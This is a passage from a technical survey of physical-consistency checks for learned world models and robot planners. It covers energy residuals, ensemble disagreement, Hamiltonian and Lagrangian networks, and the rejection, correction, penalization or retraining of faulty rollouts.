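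The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Suppose five spring models conserve energy exactly but oscillate at 0.96, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 times the true rate. After 30 seconds, neighboring models are 0.6 radians apart in phase, so they clearly disagree even though every energy residual is zero. The energy check has to run on each model separately, because checking only the average prediction would be misleading. Averaging points around a circle gives a point inside it, and here the average has lost 54% of the energy although no model has lost any.

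| Signal | What it requires | Typical errors it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy or momentum residual | Masses, velocities and forces | Timing errors and others that leave the quantity unchanged |
| Residual of a full equation | The equation and its coefficients | Broad, smooth errors, and wrong initial or boundary conditions |
| Self-consistency | Several rollouts | The same wrong object in every rollout |
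| Anchored consistency (*IMPLY*) | A simulator and two real pushes | Errors that do not change the sliding distance |
| Spread over random noise (Hansen and Wang) | One generative model | Errors that recur whatever the noise |
| Plausibility of the next state (Alrasheed and colleagues) | Recorded transitions | A plausible state that this action would not produce |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained models | Errors that all the models share |

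A physical residual and ensemble disagreement can therefore complement each other, but the benefit of combining them depends on how often the ensemble's members make the same error, which none of these studies measures.

### Direct comparisons

The closest comparisons between physical residuals and ensembles come from neural equation solvers, and they don't settle which signal predicts errors better. Gopakumar and colleagues compared their residual method with ensembles on three problems, aiming for 95% coverage. On inputs outside the training range, the ensemble intervals covered only 83% for the wave equation, 31% for Navier–Stokes and 40% for a magnetized fluid. The residual method stayed above 95% on all three.

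But the ensemble figures measure coverage of the true field, while the residual figures measure coverage of the residual, so higher residual coverage doesn't mean a more accurate warning. Recalibration probably also explains part of the gap. Ordinary fixed-width conformal intervals kept 95% coverage of the true field too, even though the error had grown by a factor of 20 to 140. A threshold calibrated on the original inputs could hardly have done this, so the researchers presumably recalibrated on the new ones. The ensembles had no such calibration.

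Chin's comparison uses the true field for every method. With a target of 90%, an ensemble of three networks covered between 82% and 98% of true values on the four problems in the table above, while the intervals adjusted by the residual covered 90% to 91%. Ordinary conformal intervals, which use no physics, covered 90% on each problem. The improvement over the ensemble therefore came from calibration. Chin doesn't report how well the ensemble's spread correlated with the error, so it can't be compared with the residual's correlation of 0.28.

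## Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks as a partial remedy

A check can detect a violation only after a model has predicted it. Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks are meant to prevent some violations by deriving the motion from a learned energy or Lagrangian.

### Motion from a learned energy

Samuel Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski introduced the Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) in 2019. The network takes the positions $q$ and momenta $p$ of a system and outputs a learned energy $\hat{H}(q, p)$. Automatic differentiation gives the slopes of $\hat{H}$, and Hamilton's equations convert them into rates of change:

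$$\dot q = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q} .$$

A numerical integrator then advances the state. Training compares the predicted trajectories with recorded ones and needs no measurements of energy. The learned energy stays constant along every predicted trajectory, because the chain rule produces two terms that cancel:

$$\frac{d\hat H}{dt} = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q}\,\dot q + \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}\,\dot p$$

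$$= \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q} = 0 .$$

Apart from the integrator's own error, this is true of any function $\hat H$, including that of an untrained network with random weights.

Momenta are an obstacle in practice, because calculating them from velocities requires the masses. The Lagrangian neural network (LNN), which Miles Cranmer and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses velocities instead. It learns a Lagrangian $L(q, \dot q)$, and the motion follows from the Euler–Lagrange equation, where $\tau$ stands for motor torques and other outside forces:

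$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \tau .$$

Let $A$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the velocities, and $B$ the matrix of mixed derivatives, once by velocity and once by position. The time derivative then expands to $A\ddot q + B\dot q$, and solving for the acceleration gives

$$\ddot q = A^{-1}\bigl(\tau + \nabla_q L - B\,\dot q\bigr).$$

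The matrix $A$ acts as the system's mass. If the network can learn any Lagrangian, this matrix may have no inverse, or it may imply a negative mass, so that a push to the right accelerates an object to the left. Deep Lagrangian Networks, which Michael Lutter, Christian Ritter and Jan Peters published in 2019, rule this out by fixing the form $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot q^\top M(q)\,\dot q - V(q)$. One network outputs the potential energy $V$. Another outputs a lower triangular matrix $K(q)$ with positive numbers on its diagonal, and $M = KK^\top$. The kinetic energy is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\|K^\top \dot q\|^2$, which is positive whenever anything moves. The acceleration becomes

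$$\ddot q = M^{-1}(q)\,\bigl(\tau - c(q, \dot q) - g(q)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is the slope of $V$ and $c$ contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which follow from how $M$ changes with $q$.

Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2024) report in *A Riemannian Framework for Learning Reduced-Order Lagrangian Dynamics* that these networks had typically handled only systems with two to five dimensions. To model a rope and a thin cloth, the researchers compress the many coordinates into a few and learn a Lagrangian for those. The model then conserves the energy of the compressed system, which only approximates the real one.

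### A pendulum with the wrong mass

The Gymnasium pendulum from an earlier section is a simple case to work through. Its only coordinate is the angle $\theta$ from upright. A perfectly trained Deep Lagrangian Network would learn $M = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and $V = 5\cos\theta$. Because $M$ is constant, $c$ is zero, and the acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta = 3\,(\tau + 5\sin\theta) = 15\sin\theta + 3\tau .$$

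From rest in the horizontal position with no torque, the acceleration is 15 radians per second squared. After one time step of 0.05 seconds, the simulator's update rule gives a speed of 0.75 radians per second and a change in angle of 0.0375 radians.

Now suppose that the network learns half the mass and half the potential, $\hat M = \tfrac{1}{6}$ and $\hat V = 2.5\cos\theta$. Its acceleration is

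$$\ddot\theta = 6\,(\tau + 2.5\sin\theta) = 15\sin\theta + 6\tau .$$

Without torque, the two networks predict the same motion, so recordings of free swings can't distinguish them. With torque, the wrong network doubles the effect of the motor. Its learned energy still changes at the rate $\tau\dot\theta$, which is the power of the motor, so the rollout passes an energy-balance test that uses the learned energy. A test with the true energy, $\tfrac{1}{6}\dot\theta^2 + 5\cos\theta$, gives a rate of $2\tau\dot\theta$. The imagined pendulum gains two joules for every joule of work the motor does, and a planner would exploit this to swing it up with a motor that is too weak.

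Training data with known torques would remove the ambiguity, but video of passive motion doesn't include them. *LaWM* (Xiao and Ghaffari, 2026) learns Lagrangians from such video and adds a penalty to the loss to fix the relative scale of mass and energy. For objects on ramps, the learned acceleration had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the sine of the measured slope angle, but the model did not recover absolute scales.

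A structured network passes a test of its own energy by construction, so a useful test has to calculate energy using masses, lengths and forces from a source other than the network. In *HaM-World* (2026), a latent world model with a Hamiltonian part, the learned energy drifted by only about 1% within episodes without motor forces or damping. But the training loss penalizes that drift, and the paper describes the learned quantity as energy-like, not as identified mechanical energy. The low drift therefore doesn't show whether the rollouts conserve mechanical energy.

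### Why these networks predict well

HNNs often predict more accurately than ordinary networks, and the usual explanation was that they conserve energy. Gruver and colleagues tested this by separating four properties that an HNN combines:

- It predicts rates of change instead of the next state.
- Positions change only through velocities.
- The learned energy stays constant.
- The motion is symplectic.

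They compared HNNs with neural ODEs, networks that output the rate of change of the state directly. They tested both on simulated pendulums with several links, either rigid or made of springs, using rollouts 20 times as long as those in training.

The HNNs had smaller rollout errors. But an HNN and a neural ODE with the same rollout error violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount, and both violations grew linearly with time. Gruver and colleagues explain that the predicted motion depends only on the slopes of the learned energy. Small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in the energy, so fitting the motion well doesn't guarantee that the learned and true energies agree.

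This argument is weaker for motion that stays in a small region. If the slopes are off by less than $\delta$ throughout a convex region, then for an exactly integrated HNN rollout that stays inside it, the error in true energy is at most $\delta$ times the distance between the first and last states, however long the rollout runs. For a neural ODE, the corresponding bound grows with time. An HNN could therefore have an advantage in very long rollouts, although these experiments did not show one.

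In the same result, models with larger rollout errors also violated the true energy more, across systems and training runs, so an energy residual would have ranked them roughly correctly. The spring models Fast and Growing showed that such a ranking can be wrong, but the errors of trained networks are apparently less one-sided than those of Fast. We can't tell from this comparison whether the residual also separates good from bad rollouts of a single model.

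To test the symplectic property, Gruver and colleagues trained neural ODEs with an extra penalty,

$$\left\| (J\,DF)^\top - J\,DF \right\|^2, \qquad J = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I \\ -I & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $F$ is the predicted rate of change and $DF$ the matrix of its derivatives. The penalty is zero everywhere exactly when some energy function generates the motion. Even with the best weight on the penalty, the improvement was negligible, and in some cases the models with less symplectic error had larger rollout errors.

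Most of the HNNs' benefit came from building in the relation between positions and velocities. When Gruver and colleagues fixed $\dot q = v$ in a neural ODE and let the network predict only the acceleration, it was nearly as accurate as the HNNs. This second-order network matched or beat the HNNs on the spring pendulums. The HNNs were more accurate on the rigid pendulums, probably because the formula for the energy is much simpler than those for the accelerations when joint angles describe the state. For a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, however, the plain neural ODE beat both the HNN and the second-order network.

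A second-order network has the kinematic identity $\dot q = v$ built in, so it satisfies a kinematic check automatically, as the spring model Stiff did. Passing the check therefore provides no evidence about the forces.

Adding drag to the pendulums made the plain HNN inaccurate because its learned energy cannot fall. An HNN with an added forcing term did well, and the second-order network nearly matched it with far fewer parameters.

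The results were worse for HNNs on OpenAI Gym robots, which are simulated in MuJoCo and make contact with the ground. Gruver and colleagues trained the models on 40,000 three-step excerpts from reinforcement-learning agents' experience and tested them on 200-step rollouts. The HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot and had trouble fitting even the training data, while the second-order networks did best. The networks had only two layers of 128 units, so larger HNNs might fit better. Still, a structured network that does well on pendulums may do badly on a walking robot.

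### A comparison on real video

Xiao and Ghaffari provide a later test on filmed objects in twelve kinds of motion, such as falling, sliding and damped swinging. Their model tracks one object through six frames, infers a Lagrangian and friction coefficients from its path, and predicts the next ten positions. The complete system had a mean error of 0.368, compared with 0.615 for the best conventional system. (The unit is the standard deviation of positions in the training data.) Most of this advantage came from better tracking. When every method received the same tracked positions, the differences were much smaller:

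| Method of prediction | Mean error |
| --- | --- |
| Second-order network without an energy function | 0.355 |
| *LaWM* (learned Lagrangian, friction inferred for each clip) | 0.368 |
| Learned Lagrangian with forces | 0.377 |
| Lagrangian neural network | 0.398 |
| Learned Lagrangian without friction | 0.420 |

These results support Gruver and colleagues, because the second-order network had the lowest mean error, though *LaWM* had a slightly lower median. Structure did help with unfamiliar motion. When Xiao and Ghaffari left three kinds of motion out of the training data, the structured methods had errors of 0.375 to 0.436 on them, compared with 0.439 to 0.488 for the others. The frictionless method, which was worst on familiar motion, was best on these. This matters for planning, because optimization tends to lead a model away from its training data. But the test covers only single objects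 over short periods, with no actions.

### Motors, friction and contact

Each extension beyond isolated, frictionless systems weakens the guarantee. The simplest adds a forcing term to the momentum equation, with $u$ for the motor command and a learned matrix $G$ for its effect:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q} + G(q, p)\,u .$$

The learned energy now changes at the rate $\dot q^\top G u$, the power that the motor supplies according to the model.

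Port-Hamiltonian models add friction. With $z$ for positions and momenta together, they have the form

$$\dot z = \bigl(J - R(z)\bigr)\nabla \hat H(z) + G(z)\,u,$$

where $R$ is a learned matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The term with $J$ leaves the energy unchanged, as in an HNN, so

$$\frac{d\hat H}{dt} = -\nabla \hat H^\top R\,\nabla \hat H + \nabla \hat H^\top G\,u .$$

The friction term can only remove energy, so the model satisfies the one-sided energy test by construction, for its own energy and its own estimate of the motor's work. It can still lose energy far too quickly, because $R$ is also learned.

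Contact doesn't fit this form well because a collision changes velocities almost instantly, whereas the equations describe smooth motion. Many designs therefore add a residual term $r(z, u)$, a general network whose contribution to the energy change, $\nabla \hat H^\top r$, can have either sign and any size.

| Model | Change in the learned energy | Guarantee that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HNN | None | The energy is constant |
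| With a forcing term | Work by the motor | The energy changes only through the motor |
| Port-Hamiltonian | Work minus dissipation | The energy rises by no more than the work |
| With a free residual | Anything | None |

An unrestricted residual, like an unrestricted contact impulse in a momentum balance, can absorb any error. Cui and Ma (2026), in *Physically Native World Models*, propose penalizing $\|r\|^2$ so that the energy function accounts for most of the motion. This makes the residual small on the training data but doesn't limit it in states that a planner reaches later. They also suggest hybrid or event-driven models, which would treat a contact as a separate event.

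Xiao and Ghaffari keep a stronger guarantee by restricting the form of the forces. Their friction coefficients cannot be negative and stay fixed for a whole clip, so friction can't act as a general correction. Only an explicit outside force can add energy. The drawback is that the model represents only one object, so it can't capture interactions between objects.

### Learning to act in structured models

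In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Adithya Ramesh and Balaraman Ravindran trained policies using a Deep Lagrangian-type network. They ran the same Dreamer-like algorithm with this model and with an ordinary network that predicts the next state, and compared both with Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free method. The seven simulated tasks involved arms, carts and poles without friction or contact, conditions that the Lagrangian form describes exactly. The table shows results for five of the tasks, where the maximum return is 1,000.

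| Task | Reduction in one-step error | Return, ordinary network | Return, Lagrangian network | Return, Soft Actor-Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 32-fold | 787 | 787 | 787 |
| Cart with two poles | 7-fold | 786 | 828 | 802 |
| Two-link arm, one motor | 17-fold | 765 | 912 | 818 |
| Cart with three poles | 20-fold | 757 | 917 | 759 |
| Three-link arm, two motors | 8-fold | 740 | 929 | 854 |

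On the pendulum, a very large gain in accuracy made no difference to the final return. Accuracy did matter in the four harder tasks, where small differences between states grow quickly. The Lagrangian version also needed between a quarter and half as many real steps as the ordinary version. But the study did not include a second-order network without an energy function, which, given Gruver and colleagues' results, might have achieved much of the improvement.

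Das, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, tested an LNN on one task, balancing the Gymnasium pendulum upright. In the Dyna framework, the policy learns from a mixture of real and imagined experience. They counted the real steps needed to reach an average return of about −200:

| Method | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| LNN, weights fitted with a Kalman filter | 28,500 |
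| LNN, ordinary training | 30,000 |
| Ordinary network with physical constraints | 36,500 |
| No model | 90,000 |

The constrained network appears to follow *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (Liu and Wang, 2021), which adds a penalty for violating the known equations of motion. The LNN uses less prior knowledge, since it has to learn the masses and the potential energy, but it did somewhat better. However, Das and colleagues did not test an unconstrained network in the same framework, so their results don't show how much any physical structure contributed.

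*PH-Dreamer* (Luan and Shi, 2026) works with camera images. It builds on R2Dreamer, a recent Dreamer variant, and projects part of that model's latent state into a small space of learned coordinates. A port-Hamiltonian equation with learned terms predicts how these coordinates change. A separate network learns an energy from the joint positions, and a late stage of training penalizes the policy for actions that change this energy strongly or abruptly.

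After 500,000 steps on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, PH-Dreamer's average return was 789, compared with 763 for R2Dreamer. These averages use the best of several training runs for each task, and one task, Cheetah Run, accounts for about 60% of the gain. PH-Dreamer's policies also used 7.8% less energy and moved 9.4% more smoothly, as measured by squared jerk.

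Better physics in the rollouts probably did not cause these gains. As Luan and Shi describe it, the port-Hamiltonian loss updates only the projection and the equation. Blocked gradients keep it from changing the recurrent model, which produces the imagined rollouts, so the equation is fitted to the rollouts but doesn't correct them. The ablation partly supports this. Energy use was 112.6 for the full method and 121.8 without the separate energy network, almost the same as R2Dreamer's 122.1. But removing the port-Hamiltonian part also raised energy use, to 117.5, which the description doesn't explain. In the published plots, the learned energy does appear to track the simulator's true mechanical energy, which is the kind of independent test a structured model needs.

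*HaM-World* includes a more informative ablation. The model divides the latent state into positions, momenta and a context that follows no Hamiltonian equation, and it mixes the Hamiltonian motion with an ordinary network's prediction. A memory module summarizes past observations, and the cross-entropy method chooses the actions.

| Version | Return, Cheetah Run | Return, Finger Spin |
| --- | --- | --- |
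| Full model | 184 | 254 |
| Without the Hamiltonian structure | 170 | 248 |
| Strictly Hamiltonian, apart from the motor term | 159 | 227 |
| Without memory | 59 | 34 |

Removing the structure reduced performance only slightly, and with three training runs per version the difference could be due to chance. The strict version performed worse than the version with no structure. Removing the memory severely reduced performance.

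The structure did not make long rollouts reliable either. *HaM-World* reports a lower latent error than TD-MPC2, a leading planning agent, on all four main tasks for rollouts of up to five steps, but on none of them at 20 steps. This comparison is uncertain because each model's error is measured in its own latent space, so the units may not be comparable.

None of these studies measured model exploitation. Ramesh and Ravindran trained policies by following gradients through the model, a method that readily finds model errors, but they did not compare predicted with actual returns. The ordinary network's failures on three tasks could therefore be due to exploitation or to gradients too inaccurate to learn from. Luan and Shi did compare imagined with real rewards, and found an average gap of 50 for PH-Dreamer and 60 for R2Dreamer. But the real figure comes from the best run and the imagined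 one is an average over runs, so the gap reflects differences between runs as well as model error. Nearly all the imagined rewards were lower than the real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher, but using the best real run could hide some overestimation.

The closest evidence comes from *HaM-World*, where planning further ahead than 6 to 14 steps lowered the return on three of four tasks. The planner may have exploited the model's errors, or errors it did not seek out may have accumulated. The theorem on exploitable models also covers structured ones, but how much the structure reduces the harm is still an open question. A test could run the same planner on a structured and an ordinary model with similar one-step errors, and measure how much each model overestimates the returns of its plans as the search expands.

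### Hamiltonian latent models of video

Cui and Ma argue for putting this structure inside video world models. One energy function applies to every starting state, so the model might need less data than one that learns each transition separately. Hamiltonian motion preserves the volume that a set of states occupies in phase space, which could keep long rollouts stable. Engineers could also inspect the energy and forces to see why a prediction failed. The paper contains no experiments, and Cui and Ma acknowledge that friction, contact and soft objects fit poorly and that learning positions and momenta from pixels is difficult.

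An experimental version followed in October 2026. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) inserts a Hamiltonian module into three large video models for robots. The module converts the latent state into learned positions and momenta, advances them with damping, and converts the result back. The paper's general equation includes the robot's action and a residual for contact, but its update rule for rollouts omits both, so it isn't clear how the action affects the latent motion.

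In a preliminary simulation of moving objects, Chen and colleagues estimated positions from the generated video and calculated the physical energy from them. This is an independent test, and the energy stayed closer to its true value with the module than without it. After 30 steps, the error in acceleration was 16% lower, but the error in position was almost unchanged (6.21 compared with 6.22). The module made the motion smoother, which would improve the result of an energy check but would be little help to a robot that had to grasp one of the objects.

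The gains on robot tasks are small. With NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 as the base model, the success rate rose from 97.8% to 98.7% on LIBERO and from 66.7% to 68.5% on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The RoboCasa gain comes mostly from one of three random seeds. Averaging the published task results for each seed gives changes of −0.8, +0.8 and +5.5 percentage points. A score for how well the gripper's path matches the real one rose from 0.670 to 0.735 with a second base model, Ctrl-World, but only from 0.282 to 0.283 with the third, EVAC.

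Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned variables need not correspond to physical quantities, and that the structure alone doesn't guarantee correct physics. Another possible cause of the gains is the module's extra loss, which compares several steps of its own rollout with the real latent states. Singh's experiments with legged robots showed that multi-step training alone can greatly reduce long-rollout errors. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same extra loss and a second-order latent transition without an energy function.

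## Using checks to reject, correct or retrain

Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks prevent only some violations, so engineers still need a way to deal with the rest. When a check flags a rollout, they can discard it, change the action that led to the violation, lower the reward, or retrain the model. These uses differ in how strongly they optimize against the check. Discarding the worst few rollouts is fairly safe even if the check misses some violations, but a policy trained for thousands of updates against the check's score is likely to learn to exploit the violations it misses.

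### Keeping the most plausible rollout

The simplest procedure is to compute a residual for each rollout and drop any rollout whose residual exceeds a threshold. When there are several candidate rollouts, an alternative is to keep the one with the best score, as *IMPLY* did with its anchored score.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, do this for generated video with a score called WMReward. It needs no masses or forces. It relies on V-JEPA 2, a latent world model from Meta that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA 2 receives eight frames of the generated video and predicts the latent vectors $\hat z_k$ of the next eight. The method then encodes the frames that the generator actually produced, giving $z_k$, and averages the mismatch over the video:

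$$S = \operatorname{mean}_k \left(1 - \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\right).$$

A low $S$ means the video developed as V-JEPA 2 predicted. Yuan and colleagues generated 16 videos for each scene and kept the one with the lowest $S$. The table shows scores on Physics-IQ, which compares each video with a recording of the real event.

| Generator and input | One video | Best of 16, chosen by Qwen3-VL | Best of 16, chosen by WMReward |
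| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGI-1, three seconds of video | 55.2 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| MAGI-1, one image | 29.8 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan2.2, one image | 38.3 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2, one image | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.4 |

Selecting videos with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL made almost no difference, while WMReward added four to seven points. Yuan and colleagues also tried guidance, which shifts the video toward a lower $S$ during denoising. Guidance alone did not help MAGI-1, but combined with selection it raised the score from 60.3 to 62.0. People comparing videos side by side judged these more physically plausible than ordinary MAGI-1 videos in 55% to 59% of cases, depending on how ties are counted.

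MAGI-1 needs about four and a half minutes on eight processors to generate one video, so 16 videos take more than an hour unless they run in parallel. With guidance, they take almost six hours. This is too slow for a planner that compares hundreds of action sequences at every step.

WMReward's score also doesn't depend on the instruction. In text-to-video generation with MAGI-1, WMReward raised the share of videos that an automatic evaluator rated physically consistent from 25.0% to 32.8%, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. Human raters found no clear drop in prompt following. Yuan and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent, and both matter a great deal when a robot handles objects.

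A low $S$ can also mean that the scene is easy to predict. *SPAR* (2026) gives examples in which WMReward ranked a less plausible video above one in which a cup gives way under a load or paper tears apart. *SPAR* subtracts the same model's error on static clips made by repeating the video's frames, which reversed the ranking in these examples. However, a video in which nothing moves has a difference of about zero, so on this difference alone it would still beat any moving video that is harder to predict than static clips of its own frames.

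Keeping only the best-scoring rollout can also hide real failures from a planner. Suppose a robot drops a cup in 20% of real attempts and the generator reproduces this rate. If every successful grasp scores slightly better than every drop, the best of 16 rollouts shows a drop only when all 16 do, which practically never happens. The planner would then treat the grasp as if it never fails. A fixed threshold avoids this problem as long as physically correct drops pass it.

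### Changing the action

A check can also correct a rollout instead of discarding it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* uses a level-set projection to change the predicted state. Another option is to change the action before the violation occurs.

In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for video world models in which a user steers a camera through a generated scene. Their benchmark, NoPeBench, drives the camera into obstacles. Its 100 main routes lead into 66 walls and 34 objects in scenes from Unreal Engine, a game engine. The model receives true frames until shortly before contact, then must generate five more seconds under the same command, such as walking forward.

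Software reconstructs the camera's path from the generated frames and places it on the true map of the scene. It counts a violation if the camera enters or passes through a solid object, or if the object vanishes. The check was correct on 94% of 391 engine-rendered videos with known outcomes.

The six models violated non-penetration on an average of 74% of routes. Five had rates between 77% and 95%, and the sixth, WorldPlay2, had a rate of 11%, but its camera backed away from the obstacle on 36% of routes. These figures describe deliberate collisions, so violations would be rarer in ordinary use. Dai and colleagues suspect the models fail because their training videos rarely show a wall blocking a command.

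Their remedy, NoPeWorld, adds a small network of under two million parameters, called a head, to each generator. The head reads the generator's hidden states, the internal activations from which the next frames arise, and the generator itself stays unchanged. For training, Dai and colleagues ran 729 videos from 44 other Unreal scenes through each generator. At each decision point they considered 34 motions: the commanded one, a stop, shortened steps and various turns. The engine's map gives the smallest gap $g$, in meters, between each motion and the nearest solid, allowing for a camera radius of 25 cm. The gap becomes a safety label

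$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{g - 0.05}{0.03}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A motion that just touches the wall gets 0.05, a gap of 5 cm gets 0.5, and a gap of 11 cm gets 0.98.

A second label measures how well a motion preserves the user's intention. The reference is the usual rule in game engines, which removes only the part of the motion that leads into the wall. If $u$ is the commanded motion and $n$ a vector of length 1 pointing straight out of the wall, the engine carries out

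$$v = u - \min(0,\; u \cdot n)\, n .$$

A camera that hits a wall head-on stops, while one that arrives at 45 degrees slides along it at 71% of its original speed. The intent label is $A = e^{-2\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is roughly the distance between the candidate motion and $v$, as a fraction of the commanded step.

The head learns to predict both labels from the hidden states, so it needs no map after training. It keeps a safe command unless another safe motion fits the intention clearly better. If the command is unsafe, it picks the safe motion with the highest predicted intent score, or a stop if no motion is safe. It reads the hidden states during the first step of generating the next chunk of video in collision mode, and one chunk earlier in prediction mode.

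Dai and colleagues compared the head with two simpler remedies. One adds a sentence to the text prompt with the obstacle's name, side and true distance, and an instruction to stop or slide the camera. The other runs an external depth estimator on the generated frames and stops the camera when the way is blocked. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Routes with a violation | Reaches the obstacle where it should stop | Share of the correct slide |
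| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 74% | 14% | 8% |
| Text prompt | 75% | 17% | 10% |
| External depth estimator | 10% | 27% | 4% |
| Head, collision mode | 16% | 51% | 15% |

The text prompt had almost no effect. The depth estimator prevented more violations than the head, but it often stopped the camera well short of the obstacle and nearly eliminated sliding. The head preserved more of the intended motion, but still only 15% of the correct slide. With WorldPlay2, it reduced violations from 11% to 1% but cut the slide from 31% to 6%.

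The comparison doesn't show that hidden states are a better source of information than depth, because the depth method could only stop, whereas the head could choose among 34 motions. A depth estimator with the same choice might also slide. The head's clearer advantage is speed. For one of the models, LingBot-World 2.0, generating a route took 54 seconds. The depth method added 14.7 seconds, while the head added 9.9 in collision mode and only 0.7 in prediction mode.

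On 50 routes with nothing in the way, the head rarely stopped the camera early or turned it back. In collision mode, it changed at least one command on 26% of these routes, mainly because it intervened on 92% of them with one model, Hy-Nomas.

A head reading the hidden states of LingBot-World 2.0 recognized unsafe commands with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.58 for a head of the same type reading the pixels of the preceding chunk. Yet the unmodified model had violations on 89% of routes. Like the pendulum network whose energy had no effect on its predictions, the generator encodes a physical fact without using it. The head's AUROC also fell from 0.83 at 0.75 seconds ahead to about 0.65 at 1.5 seconds, so it can prevent an imminent collision, but a planner can't use it to determine which of several long routes is free.

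Dai and colleagues also generated videos from 131 images that do not come from the engine, some with moving obstacles. These images have no true map, so they used two vision-language models to identify violations. Measured this way, the head reduced violations from 44% to 19% for static obstacles and from 22% to 8% for moving ones.

To test the judges, three people labeled a sample of videos. A majority agreed on 269 videos, 44 of them with violations. Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of the violations and was correct in 78% of the cases it flagged. GPT-6 Astra found 81% and was correct in 92% of the cases it flagged. Two open-weight models found only 55% and 59% of the violations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did far better than the judges in Physion-Eval, perhaps because they had to look for only one well-defined kind of error.

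If a correction changes the action, the rollout no longer shows what the planner proposed. The rollout is still useful if the real obstacle would only stop or deflect the robot. But a real robot that drives into a wall may fall over or break something, while the corrected video shows it sliding smoothly. The planner should therefore record each such change as a collision.

### Penalizing the reward

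A penalty leaves the rollout as it is and makes it less attractive to the policy. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from recorded data, subtracts an uncertainty term from each predicted reward. In the notation of *MOBODY* (2025), which uses the same kind of penalty,

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = \hat r(s,a,s') - \beta\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the uncertainty about the next state $s'$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. *MOBODY* trains seven models and sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation of their predictions for any state variable. A related method from 2020, MOReL, ends the rollout when the models disagree too much.

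One can put a physical residual in place of the uncertainty. With the energy-balance residual $\rho_t$ and a noise floor $\eta$, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = \hat r_t - \beta \max(0,\; |\rho_t| - \eta).$$

For the pendulum network that learned half the true mass, the residual is one joule per joule of motor work. The penalty makes the spurious energy less rewarding to exploit, but because it grows with motor work, it also discourages using the motor. The policy may learn to leave the pendulum hanging if $\beta$ is large, and it can still gain reward by exploiting the model's error if $\beta$ is small.

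The substitution also removes the main justification for a penalty. The penalized return can't exceed the real return if the penalty is always at least as large as the reward that the model's errors could falsely add. Guaranteeing this requires an upper limit on the error, and a residual gives only a lower limit. The spring model Fast, for example, would receive no penalty. Ensemble disagreement is not a strict upper limit either, but the two signals miss different errors, so it seems better to add a physical term to MOPO's penalty than to replace the penalty with one.

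*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* comes close to this idea. It calculates how far the policy's chosen action violates a Lagrangian equation of motion and adds the weighted result to the policy's training loss. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a strong but incorrect constraint biases a model. For example, a penalty on any change in energy would penalize a robot for standing up.

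### Retraining the model

Rejection, correction and penalties all leave the faulty model unchanged. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repairs the model using judgments of which of two imagined rollouts looks more physically realistic. These judgments must be about realism rather than task success. In a maze, a rollout that cuts through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so someone asked which rollout is better at the task might choose the unrealistic one.

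Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the log-likelihood of a rollout $\sigma$ under the model, the sum of the logarithms of its predicted transition probabilities. The method treats the difference between two rollouts as the model's own preference:

$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ preferred to } \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_1) - \ell(\sigma_2))}} .$$

The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first rollout is 50% if the model finds both equally likely, and 95% if the first has a log-likelihood 3 higher. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the judge's choices, which makes realistic transitions more likely under the model and unrealistic ones less likely. To reduce the number of labels needed, *RENEW* collects them mostly for states where the predictions of an ensemble of three models disagree. Each rollout in the experiments was a single step.

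On 10 by 10 mazes, the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% after 1,600 labels. The same number of labels from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. On 20 by 20 mazes, the share reached 94.9% with the first method and 93.2% with random states, a difference that could be due to chance.

Learning from scratch takes far more labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million to match the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. At five seconds per judgment, a person would need about two hours for 1,600 labels and almost 1,400 hours for a million. The method therefore makes sense for repairing a model that is already mostly right.

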